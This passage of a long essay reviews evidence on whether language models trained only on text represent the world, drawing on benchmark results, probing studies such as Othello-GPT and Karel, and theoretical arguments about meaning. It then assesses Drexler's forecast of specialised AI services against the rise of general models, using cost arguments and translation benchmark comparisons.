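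Brown and colleagues found 132 of the Winograd items, almost half the set, in GPT-3's training text and flagged the score, but GPT-3 did only 2.6% worse on the remaining items. The results are less impressive on WinoGrande, a larger and newer set written to be harder. GPT-3 scored 78% with examples in its prompt and GPT-4 scored 87.5%, against 94% for people.

### Which models count

LeCun predicted in January 2022 that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year later GPT-4 could easily reason about such interactions. This doesn't cleanly refute LeCun's prediction, because GPT-4 takes images and OpenAI trained it on human ratings. LeCun also said that no text explained his example, but his interview put it into words, so text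 describing it has existed since then.

Human ratings can teach a model to answer questions helpfully, but they contain little about what happens to objects on tables. Images are a more serious confound, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-4 learned from them.

Results from models trained only on text are easier to interpret. Yonatan Bisk, who argued that language learners need experience of the world, led the team that built PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Each item describes a goal, such as separating an egg yolk with a water bottle, and the model picks the better of two methods. People score about 95%. The best model when the test appeared scored 77%. GPT-3, trained only on text, scored 81% with no examples in its prompt and 83% with some. Some PIQA items had leaked into its training data, but it scored only about three points lower on the rest.

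Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is also a useful case because Meta published the model as it stood before post-training, when it had learned only to predict text. With worked examples in its prompt, the largest size solved 57% of a set of multi-step primary school word problems. A skeptic can fairly say that neither model is as dependable as a person, but these results refute the stronger claim that text contains no information from which to learn such things. LeCun's prediction was wrong in substance, although nobody ran a controlled test of his exact example on a text-only model before he published it.

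### Impossible languages

One of the two checkable claims in Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's *New York Times* essay was that programs like ChatGPT "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". Readers who typed the sentence into ChatGPT reported that it gave the right reading, that John is so stubborn that nobody can talk to him. This shows little either way, because Chomsky had used the example in print since the 1980s and ChatGPT may have learned the reading from its training text.

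The other claim was that such programs learn languages impossible for humans as easily as they learn possible ones. No known language, for instance, places a word by counting a fixed number of words along the sentence, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition think people could not acquire such a rule in the normal way. If a language model learns it just as readily, the model's success with English is little evidence of how people learn.

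Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered about 100 million words of English by various artificial rules and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version. In some versions they shuffled or reversed the words of every sentence. In another they removed the ending from each verb and put a marker four words later, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The models learned the altered languages less well than English, and the most thoroughly shuffled ones worst.

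The shuffled versions are a poor test of ease of learning. A random shuffle destroys information, so even a perfect learner would predict the text less well. A ten-word sentence has 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling it can add as much as 21.8 bits of uncertainty, or more than two bits per word. The verb marker is a fairer test because the marker's position follows an exact rule. The linguist Tim Hunter objected to that comparison too, because the marker in the control language came straight after the verb, and "zero words later" is also a counting rule. The experiment therefore compared a short distance with a longer one, while the theory is about the difference between counting and grammatical structure.

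Two studies from 2025 extended the comparison to more languages. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?*, trained models on 12 languages. The models could mostly, though imperfectly, tell real languages from impossible versions, but they did not reliably prefer word orders that exist to ones that no known language uses. Imry Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, also tested more kinds of alteration than Kallini and colleagues had, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

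Chomsky's claim was partly borne out. Models learn some impossible languages as easily as real ones, but not others, depending on how the experimenter makes a language impossible. All of this evidence comes from small models. It is relevant to whether language models are good theories of human language, but hardly at all to what they can do, since a system that learned every impossible language perfectly could still be an excellent translator.

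### Failures that remain

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple misled models by adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole test, such remarks cut scores by up to 65%, and even OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5 points. Because the researchers made the same kind of change to many problems, they could measure a failure rate, which Marcus and Davis could not do with their list.

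In June 2025 Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles grew long enough. Marcus called the paper a vindication. With eight disks the puzzle takes 255 moves, and a model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time finishes without a mistake only about 8% of the time, so one would expect even a competent but imperfect solver to collapse. Alex Lawsen replied that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could solve a much larger Tower of Hanoi if asked to write a program that prints the moves. Still, a patient person who knows the right rule can do the 255 moves by hand.

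Marcus's newer examples also became outdated quickly. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, an online thread from 2025, argues that reasoning models do much better on the kinds of tasks he was still citing because they can check their work. One participant added that reasoning models are still language models, with a lot of reinforcement learning on top.

In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, someone writing as Marcus said that his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone would not solve hallucinations (confident false statements) or reasoning. That claim has held up better than any of the prompts he used to support it, though nobody ran the experiment that could have refuted it. Developers kept enlarging their models, but the large gains in reasoning came after they added a different kind of training.

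## Whether models trained on text represent the world

Even if a newer model answered all of Marcus's old prompts correctly, he could still hold that it had no representation of the world, and Bender and Koller could still hold that it had not learned meaning. Since 2021 several groups of researchers have therefore looked inside models to find out whether anything there corresponds to the situation the training text describes.

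### Reading a model's activity and changing it

A Transformer represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to the values in that list. To probe a model, researchers label texts with some property, such as whether a door in the story is open, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone. OpenAI's researchers did this with the sentiment of reviews. If the probe also predicts the labels of new texts correctly, the activations carry information about the property.

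The simplest probe is linear. It gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the label with the highest score. A linear probe can compute little on its own, so its success suggests that the model has already computed the property. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network and might compute the property itself, just as a person who knows the rules of chess can reconstruct a position from a list of moves that doesn't show the board. A probing result therefore means little without a comparison, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

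Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. To test that, researchers alter the activations partway through the computation until the probe decodes a different state, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

### A model that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "A4". The training data contained no description of the board, colours or rules.

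The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the model's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The average was just as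 low on boards that no legal game can reach, which memorized games could not explain.

The linear probes failed because they looked for the wrong property, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. To get from there to black or white, one also has to know whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two facts. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best was right 99.6% of the time. They could then change the model's board by simple addition:

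x′ = x + αd

Here x is the list of activations, d is the direction that the probe associates with, for example, "mine", and α sets how far x is moved along d. This intervention worked as well as the more complicated method of Li and colleagues.

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that the model does not always work out the whole board before finding the legal moves. If it did, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, because any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Changing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves, so the model seems to use both methods. In 2024 another group examined the model's neurons in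 *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found that many neurons applied a narrow rule to a few particular squares, and that together these rules produced a nearly correct board.

The result holds for more than one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, all learned the layout of the board. The experiment refutes the claim that a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence can learn only which items tend to follow which. It is weaker evidence about models trained on English, because Othello has 60 "words" and fixed rules, and the moves determine the board exactly, whereas most English text leaves out nearly everything about the situation it describes.

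### Stories, colours and places

Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already tested models on ordinary sentences. (Kenneth Li, who led the Othello study, is a different person.) Their models were BART and T5, which were pretrained to fill in missing parts of text and then trained further on two kinds of simple story. In one, people give instructions to drain, pour or mix beakers of coloured liquid. The other comes from a text game in which a player moves through rooms and handles objects. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is now empty. This isn't stated in the text, but a sensible continuation cannot have the player take an apple out of the chest.

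A linear probe predicted the state of each object from the activations for the words that mention it. In the game, it got every fact about an object right 97% of the time with T5. With the beakers, it did so only 75.5% of the time, and guessing that nothing had changed would have been right 62.7% of the time. It recovered the complete situation in 54% of the game stories and 14% of the beaker stories. Probes did much worse on networks trained only on the stories, so most of this ability came from pretraining on general text.

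Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two versions of a story about beakers, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. They took T5's activations from the first version and replaced those for the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the other version. No sentence had produced this combination, which should represent two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time, compared with 38% or less with the activations from either story alone. Li, Nye and Andreas called these representations approximate and error-prone, and noted that their situations involved a handful of objects and were far simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult.

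Michael had imagined the octopus coming ashore, learning what a few colour words refer to, and working out the rest. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) reports very similar tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one test, the prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled by the position of the 1, for example "north" or "east". The model then had to label grids for directions not covered in the prompt, such as south and west. In the colour test, the prompt paired 63 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. These were the primary and secondary colours plus others from a single region of the colour space, and the model had to name colours outside that region.

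The web has many tables of RGB codes, so GPT-3 might have memorized them. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the tests in rotated worlds, where every name moves to a new place but the relations between the names stay the same, and in random worlds, where those relations disappear. The figures are the percentage of unseen concepts that GPT-3 labelled correctly at the first attempt.

| Concepts | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the right kind of word |
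|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 | under 1 |

GPT-3 scored low but clearly above chance, while GPT-2 did about as well as guessing on directions. GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one. This is good evidence that it had learned how "north" relates to "west", but it also suggests that the examples in the prompt, rather than the training text, determined what the words referred to. Michael made a similar point about the octopus. Both sides could also object that a grid of zeros is still text.

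Text can also mislead models. Writers seldom mention an object's usual colour, and Cory Paik and colleagues found in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that language models' guesses about typical colours followed what people write more closely than what the objects look like. The evidence for larger models is more encouraging. In October 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2. Unlike the Othello model, Llama 2 had learned from ordinary text. However, nearby cities also tend to appear together in print, so a rough map may only summarise which names occur together.

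### Programs without a compiler

In Bender and Koller's Java example, a model learns from code alone and must then give the result of running a program. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, built a small version of this that researchers can inspect. They used five commands from Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. The commands move the robot, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of pictures of the grid, before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself. The texts never showed the grid between commands.

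The 350-million-parameter model was trained only to predict the next token. At the end of training it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. Jin and Rinard probed its activations as it wrote, looking for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs. The strongest probe reached 82.3% accuracy.

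That probe was nonlinear, so it might have learned to execute the commands itself, from activations that held only a list of the commands so far. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. In one variant "turn left" means turn right and vice versa, and in another the meanings are reassigned so that, for example, "turn right" means move forward. They ran the model's programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the resulting states in the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, probes should do equally well under any set of meanings. The new probes did worse, so the states were easier to extract under the meanings that the model was trained on.

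The size of the drop depended on the probe. The strongest probe lost less than two points when left and right were swapped and about six under the more thorough change. A one-layer probe lost two points under the swap and twelve under the more thorough change. The swap is a mild test, because someone who knows the robot's actual path can find the swapped one by reflection. Still, much of what the strongest probe found could have come from a list of commands, and the gaps are much smaller than in the Othello study.

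| Model and probe | What the probe had to find | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello model, linear | whose disc, if any, is on a square | 99.6% | 61.8% for guessing each square's usual state |
| T5 on the text game, linear | all the facts about an object | 96.9% | 81.8% for guessing the usual outcome |
| T5 on the beakers, linear | final contents of a beaker | 75.5% | 62.7% for assuming that nothing changed |
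| Karel model, nonlinear | the robot's situation | 82.3% | 80.6% for a new probe with left and right swapped |

The Karel experiment addresses only part of the Java example, because Bender and Koller imagined code without sample inputs or outputs, whereas Jin and Rinard gave their model five samples with every program. Bender and Koller also thought developers would have to equip a model to interpret unit tests. Jin and Rinard's model learned from its samples by predicting the next token, without anyone equipping it to interpret them, so that part of the claim is wrong, at least for a language with five commands and no loops.

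### Good predictions from incoherent maps

The experiments described so far tested for structure and found some. Other researchers changed a task's conditions or looked for mistakes that a model with an accurate picture of the world would not make.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took 11 familiar tasks and changed one assumption in each. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8, it is 100. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less well in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. Performance dropped similarly when they numbered the positions in Python lists from 1 instead of 0, or swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess. They also asked simple questions to check that the model had followed the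 changed rule.

GPT-4 usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, so it had learned something general, but also procedures tied to the usual conditions. People are slower at arithmetic in base 9 too, though most could get the right answer with time and paper. The models Wu and colleagues tested had none of the reasoning training introduced later, so the size of the drop in performance may be more typical of that generation than of language models in general.

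In the 2023 paper "The Reversal Curse", Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on a fact stated in one direction often could not recall it in the other. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same effect with facts from its original training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

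A person who learns who wrote a piece of music can name the composer when given the piece, and the piece when given the composer. The models had apparently learned only to continue a sentence. They could easily reverse the same fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores facts, not from how a model handles its prompt. This counts against the idea that a language model holds an orderly catalogue of the world, but it is compatible with the beaker results, which concern situations described in the prompt.

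The most direct challenge to the Othello result was *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid directions between two points nearly every time. But a model with an accurate map should give the same possible next turns after two routes that end at the same junction, and different ones after routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed both tests. The street map they reconstructed from a model's directions included streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. Forcing detours at 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

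When the same tests were applied to Othello, a model trained on random games passed and one trained on championship games failed. Li and colleagues had seen a similar difference. Their championship model made illegal moves 5% of the time, and the best probe on it had an error rate of 9.4%, against 1.7% for the model trained on random games. They had only about 140,000 championship games, which may explain part of the difference, but random play also reaches odd positions that good players avoid. Human writing is more like the championship games, because people choose to write about only a small part of what could happen.

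In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted did not fit any sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another. They also found that models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves.

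That last result suggests why the two groups of experiments are more compatible than they seem. Distinguishing two situations lowers a model's prediction loss only if they lead to different continuations, and only in proportion to how often they do. A model of random Othello games needs to represent nearly the whole board, because any disc can soon affect which moves are legal. A model of taxi routes needs the main streets but can be wrong about side streets that taxis rarely use. The optimists argued that a model near the lowest possible loss must represent whatever produced the text. Vafa's models had a low loss, but not one near enough to that limit for the argument to apply.

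### When text could be enough in theory

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, replaced the thought experiments with definitions. In their model, a language assigns a value to each expression in each context. The learner doesn't see these values and can only ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the information that a programmer's unit test provides. It can ask any finite number of these questions, which gives it much more information than any real collection of text. It succeeds if it can then turn every expression into a representation of its own, such that the representations alone are enough to decide whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

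Some languages make this easy. Suppose that every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent, and they prove that a learner can always succeed:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, with the shortest first.
2. For a given expression, such as 2+6, go down the list and ask about each string whether it has the same value.
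3. Stop at the first match, which here is 8, and use its place in the list as the representation.
4. The expressions 4+4 and 3+5 lead to the same place, and 2+5 leads to a different one.

The search always stops, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. The learner ends up knowing exactly which expressions are equivalent, but it has never encountered eight actual objects, so an optimist and a skeptic could both cite the theorem as support.

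If values can vary with context, the guarantee no longer holds. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of Python-like programs in which a symbol M stands for a fixed number or for infinity. Each program tests whether some number n is smaller than M. If M is infinite, a learner that asks whether 10 is smaller than M, then 1,000, then a billion, will always get the answer yes. But after any finite number of questions, M could still be a finite number larger than all those tried, so the learner never reaches a representation of the test that is right for every n.

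Merrill and colleagues concluded that unit tests do not necessarily give a model enough to emulate meaning. The proof is sound, but it shows less about text than the conclusion suggests. A person who ran these programs on a real computer without looking up M would be stuck in the same way, because no finite set of tests can establish infinity. The proof also requires a representation that is right in every context, and people use most words without meeting that standard. Merrill and colleagues made no strong claims about natural language, though they expected it to be harder than code.

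Their distinction proved useful in experiments. In 2022 Zhaofeng Wu, Merrill and others trained models on artificial languages. The models learned which expressions had the same value when values were independent of context, but did worse when values depended on it. The Othello and Karel models do track values that change with context. In Othello, for example, a square's colour depends on all the earlier moves. The theorem rules out guaranteed success on every language in a family, but does not settle how well a model can do on a particular one.

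### Whether the words refer to anything

Most parties to the dispute accepted that nobody could learn what words refer to without some direct contact with the things. Anders Søgaard denied this in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023). He argued that people write about the world they live in, so the relations between words resemble the relations between things. If the resemblance is close enough, he argued, one can match words to things by comparing the two sets of relations, without being shown any of the matches.

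Researchers have trained word representations on separate English and French texts, rotated one set to fit the other, and recovered a usable dictionary. In 2024, Søgaard and colleagues reported that representations in language models partly converge with those in models trained only on images, though less for rare words and words with several meanings.

The argument fails wherever the pattern has a symmetry. If text treated left and right as mirror images, no amount of fitting could show which was which. Real text is not symmetric in this way, because most people are right-handed and most countries drive on the right, so Søgaard may be correct that text contains enough clues in practice. But the second pattern still has to come from something that perceives the world. His argument works better as a reply to the claim that text lacks the information than as evidence that a model with only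 text has already made the connection.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could. On this view, the octopus's failure to recognise a coconut doesn't settle whether his word "coconut" refers to coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text has a history that runs back to people who dealt with the things they wrote about, and that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer.

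They say "may", and it is uncertain whether a model belongs to the community in the right way. Saul Kripke, who developed much of this view, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend it to refer to the same thing as the person they got it from did. If he was right, whether a model can refer depends partly on whether it has intentions, the question Bender and Koller made central. A parrot that has learned to say "elm" from a botanist is connected to elms by the same kind of history, but few people would say it refers to them.

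*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, distinguishes linguistic meaning from speaker meaning. Linguistic meaning is what Bender and Koller call standing meaning, and speaker meaning is what a particular person intends to convey. A weather report printed by a simple program has linguistic meaning, and readers can check whether it is true, though the program intends nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument makes it plausible that a language model's sentences have at least linguistic meaning. It doesn't show that they have speaker meaning, which is the kind Bender and Koller's definition is about.

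### What evidence can settle

Some of the disputed claims are about what training produces, and experiments can refute them. By the end of 2023, the Othello studies had refuted the claim that next-item prediction produces only surface statistics. It was still unclear how accurately and completely a large model trained on ordinary text represents the world, and later work by Vafa and colleagues gives reasons to expect gaps. A cautious judgement by Christopher Potts and colleagues has held up well. In the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), they wrote that skepticism about future models might be premature and that they knew of no definitive reason why such models could not understand language.

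Several skeptics have questioned whether the representations found inside these models amount to world models. When Gurnee and Tegmark announced their maps, Marcus replied that finding correlations with latitude is not the same as finding a model of the world. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in 2025, took the narrow rules of the Othello neurons as a sign that the model had something less compact and less general than people usually mean by a world model. The neurons do look more like a patchwork than a theory, but a probe can still read 99.6% of the squares correctly from the model's activations. More experiments could change minds on either side, though the dispute is partly about what "world model" means.

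Bender and Koller define meaning differently, by tying it to what a speaker wants to achieve. Writing "A4" in a game of Othello is not meant to communicate anything, so the Othello model could not have learned meaning in their sense, however well it did. The beaker study comes closer because it uses sentences, but its probes test for the state of the beakers, not a speaker's purpose. Even a model that tracked every object in every story would not refute their thesis, so probing has not made it testable.

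Programs are the exception because the two sides agree on what a learner must get right about them and disagree only over which training texts count as form alone.

Bender has since defended the thesis with a new thought experiment. In a 2023 essay she asked readers to imagine themselves in the National Library of Thailand, unable to read Thai, with unlimited time, after someone has removed every book that contains pictures or another language. She argued that the usual ideas for getting started, such as looking for an illustrated encyclopaedia, rely on something beyond form. Søgaard's argument suggests the reply that the reader already knows the world Thai authors write about, and could in principle match patterns in the text to it, though this would take a superhuman amount of work. A language model starts without that knowledge, so the reply is weaker when applied to a model.

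In 2025 Emily Bender still maintained that language models do not understand language. She argued this in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that March, and in *The AI Con* she and the sociologist Alex Hanna called the systems "synthetic text extruding machines".

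## Whether specialised services or general models won

A system can translate a contract correctly whether or not it understands the contract in Bender and Koller's sense, so the dispute about meaning does not affect Drexler's forecast. He predicted how developers would divide the work, and the systems they built after 2019 are direct evidence of whether he was right.

### Drexler marks his own report

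In 2023 Drexler compared his report with events, section by section, and wrote that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was now translating, summarising, holding conversations, answering medical questions and writing code.

He also gave up much of his argument from complexity, that one system with every ability would need the equivalent of every service inside it. He judged that language models had undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" because they suggested how a single network could have such breadth, but he did not explain what was left of the argument.

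Drexler thought most of the rest had held up. Systems can learn and perform separately, and language models took this further than he had expected, because they pick up broad skills from text without acting in the world. Developers were using models to write training data for other models and to rate their answers, so AI was helping to improve AI without any system rewriting itself. He wrote "This has happened" of his proposal for models that predict human approval. He also thought language models strengthened his comparison between affordable machines and the brain, since they extended it from vision and speech to more obviously intellectual tasks.

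Overall, he concluded that his abstract model fitted the facts "quite well". This is fair, but the abstract model was always the part least likely to fail, because almost any arrangement in which AI does things for people can be described as a collection of services. Events could more easily contradict his expectation that separate systems would provide those services, which he gave up.

He then made a good argument to replace the one that had failed. Generality makes specialisation easier, because a developer can quickly fit a general model to a narrow role with a prompt or some fine-tuning. In 2019 Drexler had recommended the opposite, combining focused systems to get broad abilities.

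In a new forecast, he thought it very likely that the best general-purpose language services would use several models, even for tasks involving only language, and that the most versatile services would work out what a person wants and coordinate other models to do it.

### One large cost or many

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, published a more critical review the same year. He still agreed with much of Drexler's model but thought it had missed foundation models, which a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. He had understood the 2019 report to mean that companies would train a new system from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so automation would spread slowly through the economy.

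He objected that this wastes money. In an invented example, automating tasks separately costs $1,000 billion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The table gives the totals in billions of dollars.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,009 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,099 |

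More generally, let C be the cost of a separate system, F the cost of the general model and a the cost of each adaptation. For n tasks, separate systems cost nC and the general model costs F + na, so the general model is cheaper when

n > F / (C − a)

By Barnett's figures, a general model costs the same as one separate system, so it is cheaper than building a separate system for each task once there are two or more tasks. If it cost 50 times as much as one separate system, it would still be cheaper from the 51st task onwards.

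The argument depends on adaptation being cheap for every task. It was cheap for language tasks, as the small cost of InstructGPT's instruction training had shown. But Barnett's examples also included stacking boxes and driving cars, and nobody in 2023 could cheaply adapt a language model to drive safely. The advantage disappears where a is nearly as large as C.

Barnett himself gave the main reason to still expect some specialisation, which is that trained models cost money to run. Suppose a general model costs one cent per request, a smaller model made from it costs a tenth of a cent, and making the smaller one costs $100,000. The smaller model pays for itself after about 11 million requests. A popular translation service would reach that number quickly, but a tool for one law firm never would. On this account, developers specialise after training a general model, by shrinking it for a heavily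 used task. Barnett expected translation to need far less computation than the work of a chief executive.

Barnett drew two conclusions about the industry. First, only a few companies could afford the fixed cost, so foundation model development had to be highly concentrated. Drexler had left that question open, and a participant in the discussion of Barnett's review recalled Drexler saying that the whole system of services might fit on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett therefore called this an update to Drexler's model, not a contradiction of it. Second, most important AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models, so a fault in a base model could affect every system built on it.

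Barnett also thought the costs were evidence against Hanson's expectation that AI would advance through many separate tools from many sources. If most of the cost goes into one general model, a company that has paid it can go from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything in one large step.

The lump was less sudden than the example implies, as Barnett partly acknowledged. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each more general than the last, and he guessed that going from barely useful to able to do almost everything people do would take 5 to 10 further factors of ten in training computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, five factors of ten take seven or eight years, and ten take 14 to 17. That would be fast compared with most technologies, but it would not be a sudden leap by one project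 while all the others stood still.

Hanson was wrong about the many separate tools, at least for language. His expectation that no single project would leave the rest behind still held at the end of 2023, when several companies had released large models of their own.

### Translators against general models

Translation is the fairest test of the two approaches because Drexler chose it as his main example and researchers have compared translation systems for decades.

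Early in 2023, dedicated translation systems still had an advantage. Amr Hendy and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT models in 18 translation directions and found them very competitive for languages with plenty of text online, but limited for the others. Wenxiang Jiao and colleagues at Tencent found the same pattern when they compared ChatGPT with commercial services such as Google Translate. When they repeated the test with GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built specifically for translation, it did about as well as the commercial services, even between distant languages.

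The best regular comparison comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference where professionals judge translations of new texts. Its organisers subtitled their 2023 report "LLMs [large language models] are here but not quite there yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, of which research teams submitted 36 and the organisers collected 24 from language models and popular online translators. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models on 14 of the 15 language pairs that human judges assessed. Translations by human professionals were in the top group for only six pairs. The organisers cautioned that even the best systems struggled with unusual input, complex language, specialist terms and, in some language pairs, grammatical gender.

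The best translation system of 2025 was a general model that could also write code, tutor students and compose birthday poems. Most of the research teams had used language models too, usually by fine-tuning one for translation, so the competition was mostly between general models and adapted versions of them. Few entrants had built a translator from scratch.

Specialised models look better once computation is taken into account. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) describes a translation model with about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. The team compared it with general models in two modes, one in which they answer at once and one in which they first write out their reasoning, which takes at least several times as much computation. The table gives average scores over four groups of tests, on a scale of 0 to 100. Other language models did the scoring, and the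 last two columns give the scores from two different sets of judges.

| System | Type | DeepSeek and Qwen models as judges | OpenAI's open model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion | translator | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | general, answers at once | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | general, answers at once | 84.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | general, reasons first | 94.1 | 82.7 |
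| GPT-6.1-Sol | general, reasons first | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general, reasons first | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Microsoft Translator | commercial translation service | 71.1 | 69.9 |

The translator narrowly beat every general model that answered without reasoning first, including some that used more than 30 times as much computation. The best general models beat it when they reasoned before answering, but the size of their lead depends on the judges. DeepSeek's model ranked first when it was one of the two judges, and fell behind Claude and GPT when OpenAI's open model did the scoring.

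These are Tencent's own tests, and an earlier result gives reason for caution about them. In 2025 an earlier Tencent translator ranked first in WMT's automatic scores for all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human judges then placed it considerably lower. Automatic judges may reward qualities that people care less about.

On one of the team's harder tests, which uses long Chinese and English texts that require specialist knowledge, the small translator scored 88.9, below the 92.3 of Qwen3.8-Max answering at once. The team suggests that a larger model has more room to store knowledge about the world. Drexler said in 2019 that good translation needs such knowledge, and that knowledge seems to be why a general model translates well.

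### Cutting a translator out of a general model

Drexler's most definite claim was that developers who want efficiency will remove abilities a task does not need. A 2026 WMT competition came close to testing this. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 teams tried to shrink general models for translation. Most started from Google's Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model that takes up 22.7 gigabytes.

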